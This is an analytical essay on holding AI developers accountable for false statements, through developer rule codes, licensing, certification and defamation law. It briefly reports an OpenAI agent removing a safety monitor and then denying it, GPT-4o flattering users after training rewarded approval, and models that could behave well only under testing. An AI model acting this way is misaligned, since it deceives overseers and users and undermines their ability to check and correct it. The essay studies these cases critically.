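Prominent corrections are valuable because they reach readers who never complained. IPSO and the Danish council both control where a ruling appears, which is one of the better features of each.

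Outsiders can recognise a weak press complaints body by several signs. Its members can leave without losing anything. It has never used its strongest sanction, even against repeat offenders. It waits for complaints and never checks a sample of its members' work. Most cases end without a finding, and staff reject many of them without giving the complainant a reason. The Press Recognition Panel objects that a recent change to IPSO's rules lets it do this more often. A low rate of upheld complaints is a weaker sign, because a campaign that sends in thousands of duplicates can push the rate down within a week.

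## Codes, professional duties and certification for AI developers

AI developers have no equivalent of IPSO, and no complaints body can make them correct an answer. But several have published rules for how their models should behave.

### What developers' own rules require

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its AI rules, the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company treats faithfulness as the foundation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model that sincerely gave a wrong date would meet this standard, so it is a duty of honesty rather than truthfulness.

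The detailed rules determine who can override a model's honesty requirement. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gave every instruction a level of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI could override a "root" rule, such as those against contributing to catastrophic risks. "Do not lie" sat three levels lower. It forbade making false statements and withholding facts that would change the user's understanding. It even ruled out white lies, so the model could not assure a user who had cheated on a girlfriend that she would forgive the cheating.

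But a business that built an app on the model could override the rule with an explicit instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells the model to pose as a bot called Fred and to deflect or lie if anyone asks whether it runs on GPT-4. In the approved reply, Fred says it isn't sure. OpenAI wanted the model to obey such instructions "without trying to police the truth", though a business that used the output to mislead people might break OpenAI's separate usage policies. Any penalty would then depend on OpenAI acting against a paying customer. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged, so explicit instructions can still override rules at that level.

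In 2025, OpenAI ranked a model's possible responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong one. Like the scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend, this ranking puts no answer above a wrong one. OpenAI says the model should voice doubt whenever doing so would change what the user does, and more firmly where a mistake could lose someone money or harm their health. By default, it should use ordinary words such as "I think" instead of percentages. That suits users, but it makes the model's confidence harder for an auditor to check.

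The 2025 rules had the model describe the significant views on contested questions in proportion to their acceptance and the evidence for them, but answer plainly when asked whether the Earth is flat. A business could have the model promote a particular viewpoint instead, for example by arguing against affirmative action, and the user might never know. OpenAI did not let outside businesses bias ChatGPT itself in this way. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also pledged not to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity through the instructions it adds to conversations itself.

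Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is stricter about who may order a lie. It doesn't make honesty an absolute rule, but Anthropic wants it to work almost like one. A business can give Claude another name and have it keep secrets. In Fred's position, Claude could decline to reveal which model it was, but it could not deny being Claude. The constitution also forbids Claude from using true statements to mislead, which the negligent-falsehood standard does not. It calls Claude "truthful" if it sincerely asserts only what it believes, so this too is a rule of honesty. On political disputes, Claude should offer balanced information and generally keep its opinions to itself, but it should state clear empirical facts even if they are unwelcome.

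Google's guidelines for the Gemini app come closer to a rule on accuracy, because they concern what the model states, not what it believes. They cover only factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances, so a wrong dose would be a breach but most wrong dates would not. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page draft code that focuses on human control and will not guide models until 2027. The code applies to Microsoft's in-house AI, according to *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (Reuters, 2026).

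Each of these companies can rewrite its rules at any time. OpenAI and Microsoft invite public comments, but neither has to accept them. A developer can also change its model's behaviour overnight. In July 2025 xAI, which makes the assistant Grok, instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Within days Grok was posting praise of Hitler, and xAI deleted the instruction. The company later blamed other instructions that it had reactivated by mistake.

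Evidence on how well models follow the rules is limited. OpenAI conceded in 2025 that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Constantin quotes the same admission about the 2026 version. She also mentions an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. An outside study, *SpecEval* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 published rules and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. It used AI models as judges, so the figure is rough.

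OpenAI has run its own tests too, including one for political bias in October 2025. According to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, the company never defined "bias". It measured whether ChatGPT voiced political opinions, amplified users' emotional language or gave a one-sided account of a dispute. An assistant could do well on all three measures and still get the facts wrong.

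### What licensing does in medicine and law

Doctors need a licence from the General Medical Council to practise in Britain, and a tribunal can strike them off the register. American states similarly control who can practise law. The risk of losing a licence gives individuals a reason to disobey their employers. A lawyer has reason to refuse to lie to a court, even if it might mean losing a job, because lying could end their legal career.

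Professionals also owe duties to people who aren't paying them. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, a lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement to a court and must correct one already made. The rule binds junior lawyers even when a partner orders them to break it. In 2023 a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm for relying on court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, but OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had no such duty to the court.

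Computing has professional codes but no licensing requirement. The code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computer scientists, requires members to put the public good first and disclose the limitations of the systems they build. The ACM can expel a member who breaks the code, but nobody needs to belong to the ACM to write software. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports a study in which 63 students and 105 professional developers responded to ethical dilemmas. Telling participants to consider the code made no detectable difference to their decisions. People may act differently at work than in a survey, but at work they would also have a manager pressing them to act against the code.

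### Should AI engineers need a licence?

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, blames bad AI systems on engineers who don't know how to build better ones or whose employers tell them not to. She would require a licence to build commercial AI products, have engineers develop technical standards for each field of use, and let the profession regulate itself. If an engineer refused to cut corners, the company could then replace them only with another licensed engineer, who would also risk losing their licence.

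One objection is that hundreds of people work on a model and none of them writes its answers, so it would be absurd to strike one of them off because an assistant told a voter the wrong closing time for the polls. Many people also design a bridge, but a licensed civil engineer has to approve the plans and take responsibility for them. A law could similarly require a licensed engineer to approve each new version of an assistant, after checking its error rate and what its training rewarded. This would need far fewer licences than Sharma's scheme, and it would put the duty on someone who could stop the release.

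Another objection is that nobody yet knows what a competent AI engineer should know. The ACM opposed licensing software engineers in 1999 on similar grounds. American engineering boards introduced a licensing exam for them in 2013 anyway, but only 81 people had taken it by 2019, when the boards dropped it. Hardly any software jobs required the licence, so the exam's failure is an argument more against optional licensing than against licensing itself. The objection about knowledge has also weakened for truthfulness, because developers can measure error rates and know that rewarding guesses raises them.

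Self-policing is the weakest part of the proposal. Most of the leading experts work for a few companies, so the profession's disciplinary panels could end up like the PCC, on which serving editors judged their own industry. In medicine, lay people make up half of the General Medical Council's governing body, which reduces this problem. Engineers can also move to a country that doesn't require licences, so a country's law would have to apply to every assistant sold there, wherever the developer built it.

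Even in a well-run profession, members could only act on problems they know about. An engineer can refuse to release a model with a high error rate, but has to learn the error rate first, and the employer controls the tests that measure it.

### Certification and adjudication

Outside checks would not depend on an employee's courage. Evans and colleagues propose both certifiers, who would test systems before release, and adjudicators, who would rule on challenged statements. The two roles have different requirements and can fail in different ways.

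| | Certification | Adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| Information needed | Full access to the system before release | Records of statements and their context |
| Technical ability needed | Assessing how truthful a whole system is | Judging negligent falsehoods in large numbers |
| Conditions for it to matter | People treat certified systems differently from others | Many statements are open to challenge, and someone can punish breaches |
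| Institutional requirement | A guarantee that the released system is the one tested | A way to gather local evidence on disputed statements |
| Main risks | Certifiers who don't understand a new design may block it; someone could abuse the process to require "brainwashed" systems | Bad rulings could stifle original ideas; a captured body could censor individual claims |

Local evidence matters because many falsehoods are about small things. If an assistant told a shopper that a coat was in stock, an adjudicator would have to find out whether the shop had the coat that day.

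Adjudication and certification can each catch problems that the other misses. An adjudicator reviews only the statements that people challenge. A certifier can test thousands of answers that nobody would have complained about, but a developer could build a system that behaves well only when tested. Evans and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. They suggest that other organisations test released systems by trying to make them state falsehoods, then publish the results, as consumer groups do with household products. NewsGuard and the EBU already do something like this, though neither can impose a penalty.

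Certification could be optional or compulsory. In an optional scheme, a developer would pay for a certificate and display it to customers, and the certifier could withdraw it if the assistant proved unreliable. A compulsory scheme could cover an app store, an industry or a whole country. Wider coverage would let people trust an assistant without looking for a certificate, but it would also increase the damage from a badly designed standard.

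Optional certificates have a discouraging record online. TRUSTe, an American company, sold seals to websites that met its privacy standards. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Honest sites needed a seal less, and TRUSTe did not check hard enough to keep the others out. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, charged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised. An AI certifier that competed for developers' fees would face the same temptation to check too little.

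Nobody yet certifies general-purpose assistants as truthful. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, lets accredited auditors certify how a company manages its AI. A company can pass by having sound procedures, however often its AI makes errors. The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models, often before release, but mainly for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. Its work shows that developers will give outsiders early access, which is the hardest thing for a certifier to obtain. A truthfulness certifier could start with existing audits of error rates, add secret questions, and retest the public version without warning.

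### What customers reward

Some firms already have a financial reason to buy more reliable AI assistants, because they have to pay for their assistants' mistakes. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of a fee of about A$440,000 to the Australian government because a report prepared partly with AI contained invented references.

The incentive reverses when a business uses an assistant to talk to other people. A shop wants correct stock figures for itself, but may gain from telling shoppers that a hat blocks more sunlight than it does. Evans and colleagues expect resistance to high standards from anyone who wants AI to say false things or objects to it saying true ones, and from honest organisations whose claims are hard to verify. A carmaker can easily prove its fuel consumption figures, but a health agency that wanted to tell people in mid-2020 that Covid-19 was airborne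 might have feared a penalty for making a true claim that was still hard to prove.

Consumers know at once whether they like an answer, but they rarely check it. If training rewards ratings, clicks or sales, a model can learn to state pleasing falsehoods. Evans and colleagues expected in 2021 that a company would eventually notice the problem, but by then its figures might look good, so it would have little reason to intervene.

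### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025. On 25 April it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of extravagant flattery, including praise for absurd business ideas and for a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

Explaining what went wrong, the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

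A small calculation with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose training scores each reply as

(1 − w) × quality + w × approval,

where w is the weight on users' ratings. A frank reply gets 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. With w = 0.2 the frank reply wins, by 0.82 to 0.66. With w = 0.6 the flattering reply wins, by 0.78 to 0.66. The tipping point is at w = 3/7, or about 0.43, so a developer can cross it without changing anything else and without anyone deciding that flattery is good.

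The Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy, meaning flattering users or agreeing with them just to please them. But none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured it. The new version did well on the standard tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called that the wrong decision.

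A licensed engineer with a duty to the public might have backed the testers, although their vague feeling was a weak basis for defying an employer. A certifier would have done better if it had tested for flattery, which is easy to do by asking the same factual question several times, with the user stating a different opinion each time. Complaints worked quickly in this case only because the flattery was so crude that people found it funny. Subtler flattery could have lasted for months.

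OpenAI promised to change its training and its standing instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy, according to *Openai chatgpt gpt 4o update sycophantic*. It also added tests for sycophancy and said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release. Its GPT-5 model, released in August 2025, flattered users less. Many complained that it was cold and that they missed GPT-4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The October 2026 Spec still tells models not to say what they think people want to hear.

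*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments on personal conflicts, flattering replies made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. Yet they rated those replies as better and were more willing to use the model again. A developer that makes its assistant more frank may therefore lose customers to one that doesn't, which is a reason to apply the same rule to all developers.

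Advertising adds to the pressure. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 and promised that they would not influence its answers. But even if they don't, OpenAI can show more advertisements to people who spend longer talking to ChatGPT, so it gains from whatever keeps them there. In March 2026 OpenAI pledged to put users' benefit ahead of revenue. Outsiders can't tell from the answers alone whether it is keeping that pledge. They would need to see what the company rewards in training and which figures it uses to choose between versions. A certifier could require access to both as a condition of certification.

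## Suing over false statements

Certifiers and press councils can embarrass a company, but they rarely give anything to the person hurt by a false statement, whereas a court can award damages. If a newspaper wrongly calls a shopkeeper a thief, she can sue it for defamation. Losing such a case is expensive, so newspapers pay lawyers to read risky stories before publication. Nobody can vet an assistant's replies that way, so the threat of damages would have to change how developers build their systems and how quickly they fix them.

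### What the injured person has to prove

American states word their rules differently. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) lists five things a claimant must show in Delaware: the statement was defamatory, it referred to the claimant, it reached a third party, the third party would understand it as defamatory, and it caused injury.

Under the US Constitution, the person suing must also prove fault. In 1960 *The New York Times* printed an advertisement by supporters of Martin Luther King that contained small errors, such as a wrong count of King's arrests. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police in Montgomery, Alabama, won $500,000 from a local jury, although the advertisement didn't name him. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) the Supreme Court threw out the award. It held that a public official must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher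 knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term doesn't refer to ill will. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) explains that recklessness here means a high degree of awareness that the statement was probably false. The Court soon extended the rule to other public figures.

Private people can win these suits more easily than public figures. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a magazine had falsely called a Chicago lawyer a "Leninist". The Court let states hold publishers liable to private people for negligence, but not if the publisher was not at fault. At least on matters of public concern, claimants who don't prove actual malice can recover only for injury they actually suffered.

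English law is harder on publishers, who have to prove that what they printed was true. Since 2013, however, claimants have had to show serious harm to their reputation.

### Fox News and Dominion

After the 2020 presidential election, Fox News broadcast false claims that Dominion's voting machines had switched votes. Dominion sued for $1.6 billion and obtained Fox's internal messages. In one, the host Tucker Carlson wrote that Sidney Powell, a lawyer who had been making the claims on air, was lying. The judge ruled before trial that the statements were false, which left the jury to decide actual malice and damages. In April 2023, just before opening statements, Fox settled for $787.5 million.

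Dominion's settlement with Fox is about as much as private lawsuits have ever done to punish a known falsehood. It depended on Dominion's power to demand Fox's records, because nobody could have proved from the broadcasts alone what the hosts believed. The settlement didn't require Fox to apologise on air, and nobody has shown that Fox became more accurate afterwards. Bloomberg Law's *Calif. Governor's Fox Defamation Suit Advances* (2026) reports that another Delaware judge has let Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, proceed with a $787 million suit against Fox. The judge found it "reasonably conceivable" that the network had knowingly aired false statements about a phone call between Newsom and President Trump.

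### Does libel law make news more accurate?

There is little evidence that the threat of being sued makes newspapers more accurate. Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl found errors in fewer stories in American papers than in Swiss or Italian ones, although American law protects publishers more. But the comparison is weak evidence, because errors such as a wrong age or job title seldom give anyone grounds to sue.

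The evidence that libel law discourages reporting is somewhat better. British editors, publishers and lawyers interviewed for *Libel and the Media* (1997), by Eric Barendt and colleagues, described dropping or softening stories because they couldn't afford to defend them. *Defamation Law's Chilling Effect* (2004), by Chris Dent and Andrew Kenyon, found that American newspapers made damaging allegations more often than Australian ones, which faced stricter law. The comparison can't show how many of the allegations missing from Australian papers were true.

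In 2023 ChatGPT said that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, when he had in fact exposed the scandal. He threatened to sue but gave up, mainly because of the cost, according to *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026) from the Taiwanese outlet 報新聞. OpenAI corrected the newer version of ChatGPT, while the older one displayed an error message when anyone asked about him. The error message blocked the false claim but also kept users from learning that he was the whistleblower.

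### Why Walters lost

In May 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington state's attorney general. ChatGPT accurately summarized passages he pasted in, but when he gave it a link, it replied that it couldn't open documents online. He kept trying, and it made up an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money as the group's treasurer. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and Judge Tracie Cason ruled against him on 19 May 2025, ABA Journal reported.

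The reply named Walters and reached someone else, so he met those two requirements for defamation. He failed to meet the others, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) describes.

In Georgia, a statement can be defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take it as describing actual facts. Cason held that a reader in Riehl's position could not have taken ChatGPT's statements that way. ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't open the link and that its knowledge stopped at a certain date. He had also seen OpenAI's general warnings, knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and found out within an hour and a half that the story was false.

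To prove negligence, Walters had to show what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done and that OpenAI had done less. He offered no evidence on either point. OpenAI's expert testified, without contradiction, that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. Walters argued that releasing a system known to invent facts was itself negligent. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because OpenAI would be liable for every mistake however careful it was.

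Cason treated Walters as a public figure on gun rights, so he also had to prove actual malice, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Nobody at OpenAI had seen the reply before Riehl did, and Walters had no evidence that anyone there could have known it would probably be false.

**Damage.** Walters admitted that the reply had not harmed him. He couldn't claim punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

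Almost any court would have rejected the lawsuit on these facts, so it is a poor guide to stronger cases. Its treatment of negligence could still do harm if other courts copy it. Cason considered how hard OpenAI had tried to prevent falsehoods in general, not whether it had been negligent about this particular statement. ChatGPT had just said it couldn't read the document, so it arguably should not have gone on to summarise it. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, also notes that OpenAI is big enough to set the industry standard by which courts then judge it. AEI views the ruling more favourably, arguing that it gives every developer a reason to work on reducing falsehoods.

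### Wolf River and Starbuck

Unlike Walters, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says it lost business because of a false AI statement. It alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, said the state's attorney general was suing it, and that none of the pages Google cited mentioned such a case. One customer read this and cancelled a $150,000 contract. The company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million, and later estimated its damages at between $110 million and $210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the claim as much stronger than earlier ones because the company has evidence of lost business and doesn't appear to be a public figure. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had asked for a transfer too late. The case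 was still pending in mid-November.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its assistant had linked him to the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. They settled that August on undisclosed financial terms, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias and hallucination. The advisory role is an odd remedy for harm to one person, because it may give him influence over what the assistant tells other people.

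In October 2025 Starbuck sued Google over 22 statements, including that he had committed sexual assault and had shot a man in the leg. Google doesn't contend that they are true. On 24 July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the case, which Claims Journal (2026) reported as a defeat for Google. But she decided only that Starbuck might be able to prove his claims, which is all Delaware courts require at this stage. Some of his evidence would probably be too weak for a stricter test. He claims that Google's AI gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 people and that Google deliberately built it to damage him, and his evidence for both claims is the AI's own output. Google objected that he couldn't accuse the system of habitually producing falsehoods and then rely on its output. Both claims may well be hallucinations, and he'll need Google's records to prove either.

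His better argument is that Google had been warned. A public figure must prove what the responsible people at a company knew, and normally no one at a developer knows about a reply before the user reads it. Starbuck says he complained publicly in 2023 and 2024, and that Google's legal department received two letters from him before any of the 22 statements appeared. If Google's staff knew of the same falsehoods and could have stopped them but didn't, a jury could find actual malice. In practice, the *Sullivan* rule may therefore become a duty to respond to complaints, which would help people who find out what an assistant says about them.

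None of the five disputes that 報新聞 tracked, which include all of these, had led to an award of damages by 15 November 2026.

### Does Section 230 protect developers?

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, American courts can't treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. So Facebook generally isn't liable for a user's libellous post, though a newspaper can be liable for a libellous letter it prints. The protection doesn't apply if the service helped to create or develop the information.

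A developer could argue that its model only rearranges what other people wrote, in response to what the user typed. That argument is fairly persuasive when an assistant quotes a false sentence from a web page, but much less so when the assistant invents an accusation, because nobody else wrote it. The law's two sponsors, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, have said that it doesn't cover generative AI, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, but these statements don't bind courts.

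The hardest cases are those in between, where a summary distorts a real source. Google did not use Section 230 in its motion against Starbuck, so Adams did not need to rule on it. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) describes a related case, *Bouck*, in which a court let claims proceed on the theory that a social media platform's generative AI tools could make it a "creator" of unlawful content. That ruling was also preliminary and doesn't bind other courts. If higher courts extended immunity to invented statements, American defamation law would have almost no effect on assistants, even where claimants could prove the rest of their case.

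### Injunctions in Germany

German courts can order a company to stop repeating a false statement without finding that anyone was at fault. In September 2025 a Hamburg court used this power against xAI, whose assistant Grok had made a false claim about how the campaign group Campact was funded.

In January 2026, Google's AI Overviews linked a Munich publishing house to fraud and subscription traps, apparently after confusing it with other companies. The text appeared in response to a search that Google's autocomplete had suggested. The publisher's lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form. Eight days later, a similar text appeared. On 28 May, the Munich regional court banned most of the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG München I, 2026).

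The judges held Google directly liable. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, finds this theory of liability more unusual than the falsehood. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the judges reasoned that the overviews use their own wording, that they contain claims found in no source, and that victims would have no remedy if the law treated the overviews like search results. Connor of Deutsche Welle reports that Google said it would appeal.

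Four days later a Berlin court took a different view, rejecting trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results because users understand such results as summaries of other people's websites. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) finds Berlin's approach closer to how search works, and warns that Munich's could make companies too restrictive. But Munich's reasoning fits better when a result contains a claim that appears on none of the websites, because the result is then not a summary of them.

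One advantage of an injunction in cases about AI assistants is that the court doesn't have to work out what the assistant or its makers knew. But an injunction provides no compensation, and the Munich publisher waited almost four months for its own.

### Complaints under data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that is wrong. A person can complain to a regulator free of charge and doesn't have to prove harm to reputation.

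The Austrian privacy group noyb has used this rule against OpenAI. In 2024 it complained on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had told him that it could block answers about him but could not correct the date alone. In 2025 noyb complained on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, and included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children.

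OpenAI now lets people ask it to remove personal data from ChatGPT's answers, though it decides each request itself. The accuracy rule covers harmless mistakes that defamation law doesn't, such as a wrong birthday, but it protects only living people, so the Munich publisher, a company, couldn't use it.

### People who relied on a wrong answer

The person harmed is sometimes the user. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted fares for travelling to his grandmother's funeral. It said he could claim the discount after buying his ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia found negligent misrepresentation and awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and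 held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

Moffatt's claim was simple because the airline was answering questions about its own fares, and he could show exactly how much he had lost. A user of a general-purpose assistant usually has neither advantage. In a case that became public in January 2026, a user named Liang had asked a Chinese assistant about a university campus and received wrong information. When he objected, the assistant promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued for 9,999 yuan, and the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected his claim. The court held that an AI can't make a binding promise for its developer, and that the developer was liable only if it was at fault. The developer had warned users and taken recognised steps to improve accuracy, and Liang had not proved any loss.

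Wrong health advice can do far more damage. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a pastor who alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice was wrong and led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. He will have to show that the advice, rather than his own judgement, caused the delay.

### Is a wrong answer a defective product?

Europeans with such injuries may soon have another way to sue. The EU's Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses.

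The Court of Justice of the European Union considered wrong advice under the old directive in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had recommended applying grated horseradish for two to five hours to relieve pain, when it should have said minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and suffered a severe skin reaction. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and its inaccuracy had nothing to do with the paper as a physical object.

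If an assistant gave the same advice, its developer would cite *Krone* and could add that, according to the new directive's preamble, information is not a product. The user would reply that the software itself had malfunctioned, because its purpose is to answer questions, and that turning minutes into hours is as much a fault as miscalculating a dose. American courts have drawn a similar line. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a court refused to treat a mushroom guide as a product after two readers ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants, but it accepted that aeronautical charts could be products because they are technical tools. An assistant can resemble either, since it may explain history as a book would or calculate a dose as a technical tool would.

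The user's argument seems the better one for invented facts, since the falsehood comes from how the software works rather than from a human author. But even if courts agree, the directive covers only death, injury (including recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data. It does not cover a lost reputation or money lost on bad financial advice.

### Should a disclaimer defeat a claim?

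Nearly every assistant carries a notice that it can make mistakes, and OpenAI's terms tell users that they must evaluate its output for accuracy. Google has gone furthest in using such warnings as a defence. A man sued it in Illinois because an AI Overview, the text Google puts at the top of its search page, had reported that he was serving a life sentence for multiple murders (Mealey's, *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues*, 2025). Google argued in January 2026 that, because of the disclaimers, ordinary users would not believe that its overviews conveyed facts (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026).

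A disclaimer under every answer doesn't help readers tell which answer is wrong, and American law already protects careful developers by requiring plaintiffs to prove fault. These points weaken the case for disclaimers, which is that readers deserve to know how reliable a source is and that developers who can't eliminate errors need some protection. Newspapers also make mistakes every day, and no court would let one avoid liability for libel by printing "may contain errors" on its front page.

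Users don't seem to treat the notices as a reason to check. Pew research cited by Malwarebytes found that people clicked on ordinary search results about 8% of the time when an AI Overview appeared and about 15% when it didn't, though the overview may have answered some people's questions. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) expects disclaimers to carry less weight as people come to trust assistants more. The Munich court has already rejected Google's argument that users know not to trust AI blindly, on the grounds that nothing in the overview suggested its content was unreliable. The person accused of murder also never agreed to any terms.

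A specific warning deserves more weight than a general notice. ChatGPT told Riehl that it couldn't open the document he wanted it to summarise, which gave him a reason to doubt that summary. Courts could therefore ignore general notices and count only warnings that identify which claim to doubt and why. Developers might respond by attaching such warnings to every answer. This would be detectable from their logs, because the warnings would appear as often on correct answers as on wrong ones and so wouldn't help users tell them apart.

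### Falsehoods with no one to sue

Courts leave the same gap as the Danish Press Council, because most false statements don't concern anyone who could bring a case. Even the voter who arrived at a locked polling place would struggle to sue, because although she lost something valuable, she didn't lose her reputation, her health or any money.

Even financial losses can be too small or too well hidden to lead to a lawsuit. If an assistant overstates how efficient a fridge is and a million shoppers lose £5 each, they lose £5 million in total, but nobody sues over £5. They could sue as a group where the law allows it, though this would be harder because each would have received a different private answer. If an assistant falsely tells an employer that a job applicant is a criminal, she may never learn why she was turned down.

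Suppose an assistant's false statements about people cause £20 million of harm a year, but the victims who find out, sue and win account for only 1% of that harm. The developer pays £200,000 in compensation, so it has no financial reason to spend £1 million on a fix that would prevent all the harm. To give it the right incentive, courts would have to multiply each award by 100. But American courts can't award punitive damages for statements on matters of public concern without proof of actual malice, which is hard to establish when no employee saw the statement.

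Lawsuits also favour people who can afford them, as Hood discovered. They give a developer most reason to fix its assistant's false statements about celebrities and companies with good lawyers, and hardly any reason to fix false statements about vaccines. A body that can act without being a victim itself, such as a regulator or consumer agency, would have to pursue errors of the latter kind.

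## How the US fairness doctrine worked and why it ended

From 1949 to 1987, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used its power over licences to enforce the fairness doctrine, which required radio and television stations to cover controversial public issues and air opposing views on them. The doctrine set no standard of accuracy, but it is a precedent for a balance rule for AI assistants, which would also have a government agency judge how fairly companies treat disputed questions.

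### Free frequencies in return for public duties

Two stations that broadcast on the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other, so only a limited number can operate. In 1927 Congress assigned a federal commission to choose among applicants, and in 1934 it replaced that commission with the FCC. The winners paid nothing for their frequencies. In return they had to serve "the public interest, convenience or necessity", and until 1981 they had to renew their licences every three years.

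The first commission soon began to judge what stations said. In 1928 it renewed the licence of a Socialist Party station in New York, but warned the station to show regard for other people's opinions (Hazlett and Sosa, 1998, *"Chilling" the Internet?*). The next year it refused to let a Chicago station increase its transmitting power, because the station served only organised labour.

In the late 1930s the Yankee Network, a group of New England stations, broadcast editorials for and against political candidates. A company called Mayflower applied to take over the licence of Yankee's Boston station. In 1941 the FCC rejected Mayflower for misrepresentation in its application. But in the same decision it declared that stations must not take sides, and it let Yankee keep the licence only after the network promised to stop broadcasting editorials.

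The FCC reversed this ban in 1949 and gave stations two duties. They had to devote a reasonable amount of time to controversial issues that mattered to their community and provide a reasonable opportunity for contrasting views on those issues. Contrasting views did not have to get equal time, which a separate rule required for election candidates. A station could choose the speakers and the type of programme, but from the early 1960s it had to air contrasting views for free if nobody would pay for the time.

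### Balance without accuracy

The U.S. Supreme Court later described the second duty as coverage that "accurately reflects the opposing views". Stations had to represent people's views accurately, but the views themselves could be false. If a mayor understated the cost of a new bridge, a station could meet its duty by letting an opponent overstate it, without giving listeners the correct figure.

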